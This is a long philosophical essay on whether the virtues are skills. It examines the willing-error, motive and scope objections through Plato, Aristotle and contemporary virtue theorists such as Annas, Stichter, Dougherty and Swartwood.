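In the *Hippias Minor*, the travelling teacher Hippias calls Achilles truthful and Odysseus a liar, and Socrates asks him what it takes to be a liar. Someone who doesn't know what three times seven hundred is may try to lie about it and give the right answer by accident. Hippias, who is good at arithmetic, could give a false answer every time. The person best able to lie about a subject is therefore the one who knows the truth about it, and Socrates concludes that the truthful man and the liar are the same man.

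Socrates then points out that Achilles says false things too. Hippias replies that Achilles does so without meaning to, so Socrates asks whether it is better to go wrong willingly or unwillingly. In the translation on Perseus, an online library of ancient texts, Hippias agrees that a runner who runs slowly on purpose is better than one who cannot help it. He gives the same answer about deliberately falling in wrestling, singing out of tune and harming a patient. He refuses to agree only when Socrates asks about our own minds, saying it would be terrible if willing wrongdoers were better than unwilling ones.

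Socrates then argues that justice must be a power of the soul, or knowledge, or both, so the abler and wiser soul is the more just. But that soul is also better able to do shameful things, and when it does them, it does so willingly. He concludes that the person who willingly does wrong, "if there be such a man", is the good man. Hippias cannot accept this, and Socrates says he can't either. Benjamin Jowett, who translated the dialogue as the *Lesser Hippias*, was unsure whether its author meant to defend the paradox or to refute it.

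Hippias kept limiting his answers to running or archery, and he could have used that limit to give a better reply. A man who misses on purpose can be a better archer than one who misses by accident without being a better man. In the *Metaphysics*, Aristotle adds that Socrates treats a liar as someone who is able to deceive, when a liar is someone who chooses to. Aristotle also objects to the example in which Hippias says he would rather have feet that limp willingly than unwillingly. A man who limps willingly is only imitating a limp, and if he really lamed himself on purpose he would presumably be worse off.

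In the first book of the *Republic*, Socrates reaches a similar conclusion about justice. Polemarchus says that justice is useful for keeping money safe. Socrates replies that the boxer who is best at landing blows is also best at guarding against them, and that whoever knows how to protect people from a disease also knows how to give it to them secretly. So if the just man is good at guarding money, he must also be good at stealing it, and is therefore a kind of thief. Polemarchus says he no longer knows what he meant. Socrates is probably right that the two abilities go together, since guarding money and stealing it both require knowing the weaknesses of locks. But he has shown only that Polemarchus's account of justice is incomplete.

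### Willing errors

Aristotle says in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that in a craft "he who errs willingly is preferable", but in practical wisdom and the virtues he is worse. Foot drew the same contrast in *Virtues and Vices*, with the example of a good speller who misspells a word on purpose.

The objection to the skill thesis needs only two premises, that a willing error does not count against a person's skill and that a willing moral error does count against a person's virtue. If virtues were skills, a willing moral error would be a willing error in a skill, so by the first premise it would not count against the person's virtue. This contradicts the second premise, so the objection concludes that virtues are not skills.

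A teacher misspells "separate" on the blackboard to show her class the usual mistake. An accompanist who has quarrelled with a singer deliberately plays a wrong note just when the singer needs her pitch from the piano. A doctor poisons a patient who has left her money, choosing a dose whose effects will pass for his illness. None of them shows a lack of skill, and the doctor shows a good deal of it. But the accompanist was spiteful and the doctor committed murder, and acting on purpose does not excuse their characters.

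The teacher's case is different because she did nothing wrong, and there are moral cases like hers. A father who shouts at his small daughter as she runs towards the road sounds harsh on purpose, and if anyone calls him harsh, he can reasonably answer that he meant to sound that way. So the second premise is true only of acts that are wrong, and the accompanist and the doctor are the better tests.

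Aristotle explains in the ninth book of the *Metaphysics* why skills allow deliberate errors. Some powers produce only one kind of effect, as fire heats things and cannot cool them. Medicine can produce health or disease, because the account of health that a doctor works from also covers what it is to lack health. If she knows how much of a drug will steady a patient's heart, she has a fair idea how much would stop it. Aristotle says that desire or choice determines which she does, because if her knowledge did, she would have to do both at once.

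A virtue, by contrast, is a settled state that includes the choice. In the fifth book of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle compares such states with health. Healthy people walk as they do because they are healthy, but nobody limps because they are healthy, and likewise nobody cheats because they are just. Small's argument that virtue and skill differ in structure depends on this contrast. If Aristotle is right, willing errors reveal a deeper difference between the two, since having a skill leaves open what a person will do with it.

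But he does not treat the doctor's two powers as equal. Her knowledge is primarily of health, and of disease only as the absence of health. So one could say that poisoning is an abuse of medicine rather than an equally proper use of it.

### Does anybody do wrong willingly?

Socrates' words "if there be such a man" suggest that perhaps nobody does wrong willingly, and he argues for this in the *Protagoras* and the *Gorgias*. Everyone wants what is good for them, and doing wrong harms the person who does it, so wrongdoers must be mistaken about what is good. If he is right, the *Hippias Minor* shows only that a good man would be the one to do wrong willingly if anybody did.

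Socrates can then say that the doctor has the skill of medicine but lacks the skill of living, since she thinks the money is worth becoming a murderer for. Nobody can misuse the skill of living, since nobody wants to live badly. The accompanist likewise knows which note is false but is wrong to think that spoiling the song will do her any good. This reply explains the difference between virtue and other skills by virtue's subject matter, as a defender of the skill thesis needs to do.

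The teacher's case also supports it to some extent, because her reason for misspelling the word comes from outside spelling. Experts can often set aside the aims of their craft for something that matters more at the time, as when a fast runner lets a child win. But a good person already takes into account anything that would justify an apparent wrong, such as the daughter's safety, and so has no comparable reason to set goodness aside.

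The doctor who murders for money is a harder case. She may know perfectly well that murder is wrong and expect to hate herself for it, but want the money anyway. Socrates has to say, as the Stoics later did, that she does not really know it is wrong, which is hard to believe. He could define the knowledge of how to live so that anyone who has it acts on it. But this builds in the choice that Aristotle thought skill lacks, and a critic can fairly ask why such knowledge should still count as a skill.

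### Judging the person as well as the performance

Robert Roberts argued that at least some virtues survive deliberate errors. On his view, a man who chooses not to be patient may have behaved badly but has not shown that he lacks patience. Stichter (2015) disagrees in *Practical Skills and Practical Wisdom in Virtue*. Because virtues concern motivation, he argues, choosing not to exercise patience when morality requires it is a failure of patience. Stichter seems right. If a nurse snaps at a confused old man and then says she could have been patient had she wanted to, her excuse counts further against her.

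Stichter's own reply is that people who press the objection judge the performance when they discuss skill but the person when they discuss virtue. Suppose a chess master deliberately loses a game for an illegal bet. Losing without making it obvious may take great skill, and the defeat does not show that she plays badly. But her weaker opponent, who is trying to win, is better in one respect, because he is committed to the game. Stichter borrows this distinction from Gary Watson, who says that someone can be good at tennis without being a good tennis player. When we call someone kind, we judge their commitment as well as their ability, and we can judge chess players in both ways too.

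This has sensible implications for the three errors. The accompanist has a good ear but is a bad musical partner. The doctor is a bad doctor, however well she judged the dose. The teacher shows no lack of commitment to correct spelling, because she misspelled the word to help her class get it right.

But the skill thesis says that virtues are skills, and commitment seems to be missing from the chess master rather than from her skill. Dougherty (2020) presses this point in *The Importance of Roles in the Skill Analogy*. We may be able to judge every skilled person's commitment, but some will have none and still be skilled. And not everyone with a skill owes anything to the practice it belongs to. A retired doctor still knows how to treat patients, but we do not generally criticise her for staying at home.

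Stichter also points out that nobody becomes an expert, or remains one, without years of strong motivation. Dougherty answers that what a person needs in order to acquire or keep a skill need not be part of the skill. The poisoning doctor, for example, may have spent twenty years devoted to her patients, but she still has all her medical skill when she decides to kill one of them.

Stichter himself raises a further problem. A torturer can be an expert and thoroughly committed to torture, and his commitment makes him worse. If he were practically wise, he would see that he ought not to torture at all. Stichter therefore holds that virtue also requires practical wisdom, and he again attributes this difference from other skills to morality.

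### The good doctor and the good thief

Dougherty thinks both sides make the wrong comparison, and that we should compare the virtuous person with someone who is good in a role that involves a skill, such as a doctor or a cobbler, rather than with someone who merely has the skill. Someone in such a role has a job to do within a practice and ought to do it well. A good doctor has medical skill and reliably treats her patients, and in the best case she is also committed to medicine for its own sake. Dougherty finds something close to this in Aristotle, who compares good people with good flute-players, generals and shoemakers, all of whom actually do their work.

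Deliberate errors do count against people in their roles. An archer who misses on purpose in a competition is no worse a shot, but she is a worse competitor. The accompanist fails in her role because she is supposed to support the singer, but she could have played the same false note at home for fun without failing at anything. The doctor who poisons fails as a doctor. The teacher succeeds as a teacher, and it is hard to see what other role she could be failing in, since being a speller is not a role.

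Suppose, though, that the doctor had retired before she poisoned her brother. She would have no patients to fail, but the murder would be just as wrong. Dougherty suggests that being human is itself a role, with living as its practice, so he could say that she fails as a human being, a role she cannot retire from.

As Dougherty recognises, this reply keeps the comparison but gives up the skill thesis. If being virtuous means being good in a role that involves a skill, then a virtue is not simply a skill, because it also includes commitment. The willing-error objection therefore succeeds against the claim that honesty is a skill, but not against the claim that being good is like being a good doctor. The second claim may be enough for someone who only wants to understand how people become good.

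The comparison is also appealing partly because we approve of medicine. Dougherty allows that some roles, such as that of thief, harm society. In the *Zhuangzi*, a classic of Chinese philosophy, a robber claims a "way" of his own. A thief who chooses to leave a poor family's savings where he found them has failed as a thief, and we think better of him for it. So failing in a role on purpose is a moral fault only if the role was worth filling well. Dougherty leaves such questions to practical wisdom, which has to fit a person's roles together into a whole life.

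### The courageous villain

People can misuse an ability by doing something well for a bad purpose, as well as by doing it badly on purpose. A bank robber who walks calmly past armed guards does nothing cowardly. If he has the virtue of courage, at least one virtue can serve a bad end as easily as a skill can.

Philosophers disagree about whether a robber who faces danger well has courage. Peter Geach preferred not to call it courage when someone faces danger in an evil cause. This protects the objection that virtues, unlike skills, cannot be misused, but it seems to be only a decision about how to use the word, since the robber masters his fear much as a firefighter does. Foot took a subtler view, comparing courage to a poison, which does not act as a poison everywhere. Courage is a virtue, but it may not act as one in a murderer. Alasdair MacIntyre, in *After Virtue*, imagined the moral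 re-education of a committed Nazi, who would have to learn humility and charity but would not have to unlearn what he knew about facing danger. Dougherty lists MacIntyre and Zagzebski among those who argue that virtues can have bad ends, and calls the opposite view especially contentious.

Annas argues that people rarely become vicious on a large scale without courage and temperance, because someone who can't face danger or resist temptation will not get far with any project. She thinks this gives villains some inner conflict, because being brave involves valuing bravery for itself and not just as a tool. This may be true of some villains, but we can easily imagine a gangster who despises cowards, prides himself on his nerve and kills shopkeepers without any conflict.

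Whether courage can be misused seems to depend on what it includes. If it is only the ability to act well while afraid, a robber can have it, and it is much like a skill. If it includes judging which things are worth the danger, a robber who risks his life and other people's for money lacks it. Anyone who says that nobody can misuse courage has to define it the second way, so that having courage already takes some practical wisdom.

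### Whether vice is a skill

Cruel and dishonest people often show intelligence that looks like skill. A cruel man may read other people's feelings as accurately as a tactful one, and so know which remark will hurt most. Perhaps tact and cruelty are the same skill, used either to comfort or to wound.

In *Virtue, Skill and Vice* Annas rejects this suggestion, partly because it makes virtue an ability that someone could learn first and direct at good ends later. The suggestion also fails to explain why vicious people typically do wrong without struggle. A skilled cricketer who takes money from gamblers to play badly at an agreed point in a match may be ashamed or content, and his skill does not determine which. Nor do people learn cowardice as they learn courage, since soldiers who run away do not worry about whether they were cowardly enough.

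Annas's own explanation is that the learning itself goes wrong. She imagines a son who learns the family business from his honest father. He learns the trade and how to sell, but at every stage he attends only to how much money each thing makes, and so he discovers profitable ways to cheat clients that never occurred to his father. He isn't trying to become dishonest. He wants money, as his father did, but without honesty as a limit on how he gets it. Annas identifies his ability with what Aristotle called cleverness, the ability to find the means to any end, good or bad. As he gets used to cheating, he becomes surer that fairness is for losers, which makes him care about it even less.

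If Annas is right, vice is not a skill, though vicious people learn much of what they know in the same way as good people. Her explanation fits dishonest and greedy people, who want ordinary things such as money and status. It fits cruel people less well, because a cruel person may want to hurt others for its own sake and may work at his remarks as carefully as a comedian works at jokes. Annas deliberately leaves aside people who aspire to evil, but the cruel person seems to be one of them in a small way, and he has much of the drive to aspire that she finds in genuine skill.

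Dougherty compares the vicious person to someone who fills a role badly, such as a bad doctor or cobbler. This answers Zagzebski's argument that skills have no contrary, since a bad doctor is not just someone who has never studied medicine. But a "bad builder" can be someone whose walls fall down or someone who hides cheap mortar behind good plaster, and only the second is much like the son. The son has learned everything his father could teach him about the business, so more practice would only make him better at cheating.

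## Motive and feeling in skill and in virtue

The son who learned to cheat his father's clients was as skilled as his father but did not share his father's motives. Many philosophers think the main difference between skill and virtue is that we judge a skill by the performance alone, while virtue also requires acting for the right reason and with fitting feeling. A surgeon who removes an appendix cleanly has shown her skill whatever her motives, but a man who visits his sick aunt every Sunday has not yet shown that he is kind, because he may be hoping to inherit her money.

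The objection goes back to Aristotle's requirement that a virtuous person choose the act for its own sake. Modern versions often treat two differences as one.

### Unused skills and paid performances

One difference between skill and virtue is that a person can have a skill without using it. A woman who speaks Portuguese but has had nobody to speak it with for a year still speaks Portuguese, but a man who could help people tactfully and never bothers to is not kind. Dougherty lists this as the objection that a skill is only a capacity to act well, while a virtue is a disposition to do so, and a virtuous person generally does act well.

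The other difference concerns motive. A violinist may play a concerto beautifully to humiliate a rival, or because the fee is large, and neither motive makes her playing less skilful. An argument that experts must keep practising does not explain why her motive seems not to matter, because she is using her skill.

Three cases help to distinguish using an ability for the wrong reasons from not using it. A pianist plays superbly but hates music. Her parents made her practise, she turned out to be good at it, and concerts now pay her mortgage. A nurse comforts frightened patients better than anyone else on his ward, but does it only for his wages. Joan helped anyone on her street who needed it for thirty years, but she has just nursed her husband through a long illness and has no energy left to help anybody. The pianist and the nurse use their abilities for what look like the wrong reasons,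 whereas Joan had the right reasons but has stopped helping.

### Zagzebski and Wallace

Zagzebski bases the objection on a theory of emotion. For her, a motive is an emotion that starts an action and directs it towards an end, and a motivation is a lasting tendency to have motives of a certain kind. Benevolent people tend to have feelings that direct them towards other people's welfare. The nurse has no such feelings, so he is not benevolent, however well he does his job. People with a virtuous motive want to succeed, so they also want to learn the skills they need, and this is part of why she puts virtue before skill.

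She adds that skills, as G. H. von Wright had argued, are tied to particular activities, while kindness is not. Some virtues, perhaps including humility and hope, may have no matching skill. Good motives do not guarantee the reliable success she requires. For example, a woman with a dependent personality may easily come to want autonomy but find it much harder to become autonomous.

Stichter answers that motive comes first in learning the piano too, since nobody practises for years without wanting something. He grants that motive defines virtue more than it defines other skills, but attributes this to the subject matter. A chess player who doesn't try her best does nobody serious harm, whereas it nearly always matters whether people are honest or kind.

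Wallace also contrasted the kinds of difficulty that skill and virtue involve. Zagzebski argues similarly that a skill is the mastery of techniques, which are difficult in themselves. A somersault is hard even for a gymnast who wants to do one, while returning a lost wallet is easy unless you want to keep the money. In virtue, she says, "the difficulties involved are due to contrary inclinations", past or present.

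This is plausible about the wallet. But Stichter points out that laziness, one of the inclinations she mentions, hinders musicians too, and that honest people may struggle to work out what honesty requires. Zagzebski's own examples of moral skills, such as knowing what to say to the bereaved, also involve a good deal of technique. These difficulties may belong to the skills and not to the virtues they serve, but she requires virtuous people to succeed reliably, so they must have overcome many of them. Joan's difficulty is of neither kind. She knows how to help and has no wish to do anything else, but she is exhausted, as a musician can be. The argument from difficulty therefore does little to separate virtue from skill, but its weakness does not affect the point about reasons.

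### What keeps experts going

Stichter's main reply is that high skill already demands strong motivation. According to research he cites, coaches and expert performers rank the desire to succeed as the most important factor in eventual success. Studies of ageing experts also suggest that maintaining a skill takes as much effort as acquiring it, and that the benefits are increasingly limited to the skills people still practise.

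This weakens the first difference without removing it. A surgeon can take a year's leave and come back nearly as good, but someone who decided to stop being kind for a year would not have been very kind to begin with. Dougherty's objection that what people need to acquire a skill need not be part of the skill also applies to Annas, who thinks that skills of the relevant kind require a continuing drive to improve. Dougherty replies that the best builder in the world may remain the best after losing the desire to improve.

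The reply has even less effect on the second difference. The pianist has wanted to succeed since she was a girl and practises four hours a day. The evidence shows that experts have strong motives, but these can include money, fame and fear of a parent. Stichter also quotes Narvaez, who says that an expert "desires excellence in the domain" and that learning a skill changes a person's perceptions and desires. This is probably true of most pianists, and may be true of this one, who would be ashamed of a smudged scale. Similarly, the nurse may be proud that he can calm patients when his colleagues can't, but taking pride in comforting people well is different from caring whether they suffer.

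### Birondo's richer idea of expertise

Stichter can appeal to his distinction between judging performances and judging performers. Birondo thinks this still concedes too much. On his view, someone with ability alone has only an "anemic" skill, and real expertise in a demanding field such as medicine, law or farming combines ability with care for the field's end.

Birondo imagines a doctor who makes only half-hearted attempts at routine life-saving operations. If she says she could do it if she really wanted to, she reminds him of a husband who says the same about being faithful. Birondo also tells a story, without vouching for the exact numbers, about the basketball player Samuel Dalembert. Before the last game of a season, a coach told Dalembert that he would earn a $50,000 bonus if he reached a certain number of rebounds. He needed 18 more and had been averaging 8.6 a game, but he had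 all 18 by half-time. Birondo takes this to count against Dalembert's expertise as a basketball player.

Both examples are persuasive, but mainly about effort. Dalembert's season seems flawed because he evidently could have done more in the earlier games. If he had taken 18 rebounds every night and cared only about the money, few coaches would have questioned his expertise.

Birondo has a better example from Justin Oakley and Dean Cocking. If efficiency replaced health as the overriding guide to how a doctor used her skills, they say, we could ask whether she was still practising medicine. Her motive would presumably affect what she did, since she might send patients home too early. The nurse's motive could have similar effects. He has a reason to comfort patients as long as his manager notices how they feel, but not on a night when the manager counts only completed charts. Caring about the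 end can therefore make someone reliable in situations that his other incentives do not cover.

However, we could give the nurse a contract that covers every situation and pays him for each act of comfort. He would then do exactly what a kind nurse would do, but he still wouldn't be kind. This may be nearly enough for the patients. Stichter makes the same point about a trader who deals fairly only because it is good for business, whose customers still get a fair deal. But a patient who found out about the contract might feel less comforted, because the belief that somebody cares is part of what comforts people.

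The pianist is harder to fault. Birondo would have to say that her expertise is impaired, although nobody in the audience could hear the impairment. Dougherty's view is easier to accept. He imagines Serena Williams winning Wimbledon and then saying that she doesn't care about tennis and played only for the prize money. He thinks this would make her a less than ideal tennis player, though not necessarily a bad one. The pianist may likewise be a less than ideal musician, even though her skill is complete.

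### Feeling as a way of noticing

A different reply accepts that virtue needs fitting feeling and holds that feeling is itself a trained way of noticing what matters. On this view, children who learn to be kind come to feel what kindness requires, and through that feeling they see what to do. They do not first learn facts and then acquire a wish to act on them.

In *Seeing What to Do*, Sabine Doring defends the account of emotion this reply depends on. She argues that emotions are affective perceptions. Like sight, they represent the world as a certain way, but they also move us to act. Fear, for example, presents a growling dog as dangerous and makes us step back. Because emotions represent the world, they can justify a judgement without inference. Doring concludes that acting rightly depends much more on seeing things correctly than on reasoning correctly from what we see.

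This fits the view of the psychologists Narvaez and Daniel Lapsley, whom Stichter quotes, that experts perceive a situation, including what they can do in it, differently from novices. A fire commander looking at a burning house sees where to send her crew, which a recruit does not. A host who feels uneasy because one guest has gone quiet may be noticing something in the same way. If so, the right motive comes from seeing the situation properly, and critics of the skill thesis are wrong to treat the two as separate.

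The example of the pianist gives this reply some support. She probably has to feel the tension in the harmony to know how long to hold back a phrase, and she has learned to feel it through years of training. So feeling can be part of a skill. Yet she can feel this tension and still hate music, perhaps because of what she has given up for it, so skilled feeling need not include love of what one does.

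The nurse is harder to explain. He reads fear as accurately as anyone, but it doesn't move him. Defenders of the reply can say that he sees the patient's fear but doesn't see it as a reason to stay. If he were simply failing to notice something, we would expect him to miss things that a kind nurse catches. Many unfeeling nurses probably do, but this one misses nothing that affects his work. Saying that he still fails to see the patient properly counts caring as part of seeing, which makes the reply circular. The reply is more convincing as an account of how people usually become perceptive than as proof that nobody can be perceptive without caring.

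A person can feel the demands of one virtue without knowing what to do. A nurse full of pity for one patient, for example, may leave four others waiting. Stichter quotes Daniel Jacobson, who points out that someone with moral knowledge must also see what to do all things considered.

Joan's case depends on what has happened to her feelings. If she still listens for her neighbour's cough and lies awake because she hasn't gone round, she is like a pianist with a broken wrist. It would be harsh to say she has lost her kindness, although Zagzebski's demand for reliable success seems to imply it. If she now hears the cough as mere noise, then on the perceptual view she is more like a pianist who is losing her hearing, because part of the ability itself has gone. Even so, most of her neighbours would say she was worn out rather than unkind, and would expect her to recover. Stichter says that sometimes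 failing even to attempt kindness shows that a person does not fully have the virtue. This is right about someone who can't be bothered, but it seems wrong about Joan.

### Where the commitment belongs

The nurse with the perfect contract still lacks something, and none of the three replies explains this away. A defender of the skill analogy can say either that virtue is a skill plus a moral commitment or that the commitment is part of the skill.

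Stichter's position is closer to the first, since he traces the demand for a good motive to morality. But, as Dougherty objected, someone can lack the commitment and still have the skill. Morality can explain why we expect the nurse to care without showing that he is unable to care. Anyone who takes this option must accept that virtues are not simply skills. They must also explain separately how people come to care, since the nurse could take every course in talking to patients and be no kinder afterward. But they can agree with nearly everyone that the pianist has all the skill she seems to have.

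Birondo takes the second option, which has greater drawbacks. He has to deny full expertise to people whose work is faultless. He also allows that his richer kind of expertise may not exist in draughts or bricklaying, so the comparison depends on a few demanding practices, much as Annas's 1995 version depended on medicine. He admits that his view undermines one reason for comparing virtue to skill, which was to learn from psychology how people could become better. If psychologists have studied only anemic skills, we may learn little from their results about acquiring virtue. Birondo thinks philosophers should pay more attention to the social settings in which people learn.

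Drug cartel hitmen raise the same problem as Stichter's committed torturer. Birondo accepts that they could show genuine expertise in his sense, although he says their apparent courage only resembles the virtue. A hitman devoted to his work is then more of an expert than one who does it for the money, but no better a man. Birondo does say that experts have to think about their ends. A doctor, for instance, may have to decide whether pursuing health means removing life support from an incurably suffering patient who has asked for it. But this is a question about what medicine requires, and a hitman can think just as carefully about what his trade requires.

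The first option therefore seems better. Its main difficulty is explaining where the commitment comes from. Stichter suggests that Aristotle would look to childhood, when people can learn to want noble things before they have the experience to achieve them. It may be too late for the nurse to learn this way, but adults sometimes grow fond of people they first looked after for money. Practice seems to play some part, since they would not have grown fond without the daily work, although they were not practising fondness itself.

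## Skills with one field and virtue for a whole life

A nurse can stop nursing when his shift ends, but if he is kind, he is still kind on the bus home. The scope objection to the skill thesis starts from this difference. A skill has a limited field and a goal set in advance, and people can give it up when they like. Virtue applies in every part of life and at all times, and it includes judging which goals matter more than others.

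Aristotle says in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that people with practical wisdom deliberate well about living well in general, not only in some particular respect such as health. Suppose a doctor has promised her nine-year-old daughter that she will be at the school concert at seven. At half past five a man comes in with a pain that is probably indigestion but could be his heart. The doctor knows from her medical training which tests he needs and how well the colleague on the evening shift would look after him. That training doesn't cover how much weight to give the promise, or whether it matters that she broke the last two.

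Defenders of the skill thesis can answer the point about time off fairly easily. Nobody can retire from living the way a doctor can retire from medicine, so honesty always applies. This difference comes from morality's subject matter, so by Stichter's rule it does not count against the thesis. The point about ends is harder to answer.

### Whether the end of a skill is fixed

Stichter accepts much of this. He imagines an expert tennis player who stops to help at a car accident on her way to a match, knowing she will miss it. She is right that saving lives matters more than tennis, but this does not make her a better tennis player, because the goal of tennis is to win, however much or little winning matters.

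Birondo doubts that this separates virtue from skill. On Aristotle's view, human life has a fixed end too, *eudaimonia* or living well, and people have to work out what living well amounts to in a particular situation. Doctors likewise have to work out what health amounts to in a particular case, as in his example of the patient who asks to be taken off life support.

Birondo is right that a fixed end can still leave a great deal to decide. But the doctor with the concert may already be quite sure that the patient would be slightly safer if she stayed. She wants to know whether that small gain should give way to her promise, and she can't work that out by thinking only about health. If any expertise would help her, its field would have to include both medicine and families.

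### Practical wisdom as an expert skill

Swartwood argues in *Wisdom as an Expert Skill* (2013) that practical wisdom is expertise in deciding how to live, all things considered. These decisions are complex, often have to be made quickly, and can be as hard to carry out as to make. He therefore compares practical wisdom to skills with the same features, such as firefighting, rather than to skills in general.

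His argument has a philosophical half and an empirical half. In the first he argues that practical wisdom is a kind of understanding, which he treats as an ability to see, across a wide range of situations, which features call for which response. A dog trainer has this ability in her own field. When a dog avoids people's eyes, she sees that she should reward eye contact with treats. She may also have to notice that she is tired, or afraid of the dog, and do something about it. (Chess players have less need of this, since once they have found a good move it isn't hard to make it.)

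For the second half, Swartwood turns to research on how experts make decisions in demanding fields. A fire commander usually recognises a familiar pattern and acts on it, but she deliberates when a fire is unlike the others. He concludes that such experts have five abilities: intuition, deliberation, metacognition (keeping watch on one's own thinking), self-regulation and self-cultivation. He argues that wise people have them too, since practical wisdom is the same kind of understanding. He thinks this settles the dispute between Annas and Stichter over articulacy, because a wise person relies heavily on intuition but also reflects, and acquires some principles by reflecting.

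Swartwood also answers the point about ends. A fire commander wants to put the fire out, keep her crew safe, protect the residents and save property, and sometimes she has to choose between these goals. He thinks a wise person reasons in much the same way. A woman who learns that her dying brother's wife has been unfaithful has to work out whether it would be kinder to spare him or to tell him gently something he might want to know.

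Stichter replies that firefighting then has several fixed goals instead of one. The commander has to balance them, but she does not have to ask whether they are worth pursuing, and practical wisdom includes asking this. He seems right about the commander, but he may be expecting too much of wisdom in ordinary decisions. The doctor balances health against a promise without questioning whether either matters, as the commander balances her crew's safety against the residents', though the doctor has a larger set of goals. Stichter's point is stronger for less common questions, such as when someone asks whether the career he has pursued since he was twenty was ever worth what his family gave up for it.

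Swartwood grants that an expert firefighter could use her understanding to set destructive fires, while a person with practical wisdom cannot use it for bad ends. He attributes this difference to the goals of firefighting being narrower than those of living well. On his account, a good upbringing gives people the right general goals, and practice then teaches them what those goals require in particular cases. Stichter objects that this reduces wisdom to skill that happens to be aimed at the right things.

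The objection matters because many people are brought up with the wrong goals. Stichter gives the example of someone trying to be the best Nazi he can be, and cites Snow's work on how false beliefs about women and enslaved African Americans led people to mistaken ideas of which traits were virtues in them. These mistakes often suited those who made them. A plantation owner might have had all five of Swartwood's abilities and used them to run his plantation smoothly. Swartwood would say, correctly, that the man was not wise. But it is not clear that practising the abilities would have shown him why, unless he had used them to examine his goals. Examining one's goals is the part of wisdom that Stichter thinks lies outside skill.

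In *Wisdom*, a book-length defence of the skill model, Tsai argues that experts can and should deliberate about the final ends of their own fields. This is plausible for some fields, such as medicine. Doctors argue about whether it should aim at longer life or less suffering, and a doctor who had never thought about the question would be a worse doctor. It is less plausible for chess, where the rules fix checkmate as the aim. Even in medicine, deliberating about the end of one's own field is different from weighing that end against going to a child's concert.

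Tsai's main argument is that a person is wise if and only if she knows how to live well, and that she knows how to live well if and only if she has skill or expertise in living well. Tsai concludes that wisdom is a kind of skill, a stronger claim than that wisdom resembles a skill. The argument is valid, but someone who doubts that people can be skilled at living will reject the second premise.

Tsai has a better argument against Stichter, who holds that the virtues are skills but that practical wisdom is not, partly because its goal is so vague. Tsai replies that virtue and wisdom can have the same ultimate goal, a good life. If that goal is too vague for wisdom to be a skill, it is also too vague for virtue to be one. Stichter can answer that kindness and courage also have nearer goals, such as comforting this person or getting across that river, and that people can tell whether they have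 reached them. But he then has to explain how someone knows that comforting this person was the right goal, and for that he needs practical wisdom again.

### Whether living is a field with standards

Chess has rules that define winning, and players can find out how good they are. Swartwood remarks that a supposed chess expert would lose his claim to expertise if he turned out to have beaten only inexperienced six-year-olds. He also reports research showing that in some fields the so-called experts do no better than novices or people using simple decision aids. In *Conditions for intuitive expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein conclude that the likely quality of an intuitive judgement depends on how predictable the environment is and whether the person has had a chance to learn its regularities.

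Alfano's doubts about feedback in moral life therefore apply to wisdom too, probably with more force. Jacobson argued that nobody gets good enough feedback on decisions about what to do all things considered. The people around us react to our decisions, but their reactions are often parochial. Swartwood believes the skill model can meet this objection. He suggests that reflection supplies some of the feedback by showing a person whether her decisions fit together into a life that is good on the whole. The doctor might notice, for example, that she has broken four promises to her daughter this year and none to a patient. Noticing this helps her, but a man who was perfectly consistent in his selfishness would find nothing to correct.

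*Wisdom as Knowing How to Live Well* (Tsai, 2023) discusses Stephen Grimm's proposal that knowing how to live well has three components: knowing what is good or important for well-being, knowing how one stands in relation to it, and having a strategy for getting it. The strategy is the part most like a skill. A woman who has decided that friendship matters and that she has neglected it can try ringing people more often and see what happens, but she has no similar way of testing whether friendship matters more than her work. Robert Nozick drew up a longer list, which includes recognising dangers, understanding other people's motives and knowing the true value of things. He admitted that he knew of no single structure that connected all the items.

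Tsai does propose a standard. He ties wisdom to well-being, which he understands as the overall success of a person's attitudes, presumably including desires and aims. This would make it easier to judge whether somebody is living well, but it seems to wrongly count the son who got rich by cheating his father's clients as living well if money is what he most wants and he is content with it. A standard that excluded him would need to include a view about which desires are worth having, and people disagree about that, whereas chess players agree about what counts as checkmate. Living is perhaps like medicine would be if doctors had never agreed what health was. Some doctors would still be better than others at setting bones, but nobody could say who was the best doctor overall.

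### How far abilities and traits carry over

If practical wisdom were one general skill, getting better at one part of life should help with the others. Research on ordinary skills gives little reason to expect this. Psychologists call it far transfer when practice at one thing improves performance at something quite different. In a series of meta-analyses, Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet found little evidence that learning chess or music makes children better at unrelated school subjects, particularly in the best-controlled studies. By analogy, a violin teacher who has learned to be patient with beginners might be no more patient with her husband.

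The analogy is loose, because these studies measured mental abilities and school results, not character. Two moral situations may also have more in common than chess and fractions do. A man who flatters both his boss and his friends is usually giving in to the same wish to be liked, and if he learns to resist it at work, he may find it easier to resist with his friends.

More direct evidence comes from Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May's 1928 study of schoolchildren's honesty, which Adams cited against Annas. They gave children chances to cheat, lie and steal in a variety of settings, with no reason to think they would be caught, rather than relying on other people's reports. From the weak correlations that Adams mentions, Hartshorne and May concluded that honesty was less a general trait than a collection of habits tied to particular situations.

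Psychologists who later reanalysed the results, such as Roger Burton, were less sceptical and found signs of a modest general tendency underneath the differences. A single test is also a crude measure. A good fielder may take one catch and drop the next, so his record over a season is a much better guide to his ability. Some children may therefore be more honest than others overall even though single tests correlate weakly, but the low correlations do rule out most children being honest everywhere or dishonest everywhere.

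One could infer that virtues are narrow. A boy may never copy in an exam but regularly lie to his mother about where he has been. On this view he has one narrow virtue, honesty in exams, and lacks another, honesty at home, rather than having half of a single virtue called honesty. This fits the skill thesis quite well if someone as specialized as a heart surgeon counts as an expert, but it does not fit the view of Annas, who sided with Socrates about Ion.

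### Stichter's reply to the situationists

Hartshorne and May's results also became part of a wider attack on virtue ethics. Philosophers known as situationists pointed to experiments in which seemingly trivial features of a situation changed how people behaved, and concluded that few people have the broad, stable traits that virtue ethics describes. Alfano, who has pressed this challenge himself, now says that almost all the studies of the strangest influences, such as the idea that holding a hot drink makes people treat others more kindly, have failed to replicate. Other findings are easier to understand. For example, people often fail to help in an emergency when bystanders are ignoring it, perhaps because they infer that somebody has already checked and found nothing wrong.

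Stichter replies that if full virtue is as rare as expertise, most subjects in an experiment on ordinary people will not be experts in honesty or kindness. He quotes Christian Miller, who says that virtue ethicists never expected virtue to be widespread. Stichter adds that there is independent evidence that experts are few, so this reply is not invented to save the theory. According to Alfano, Stichter's book also treats the experiments as a list of problems to work on. Someone who knows about the bystander effect can form an if-then plan for what to do if she sees a man lying on the pavement and nobody stopping.

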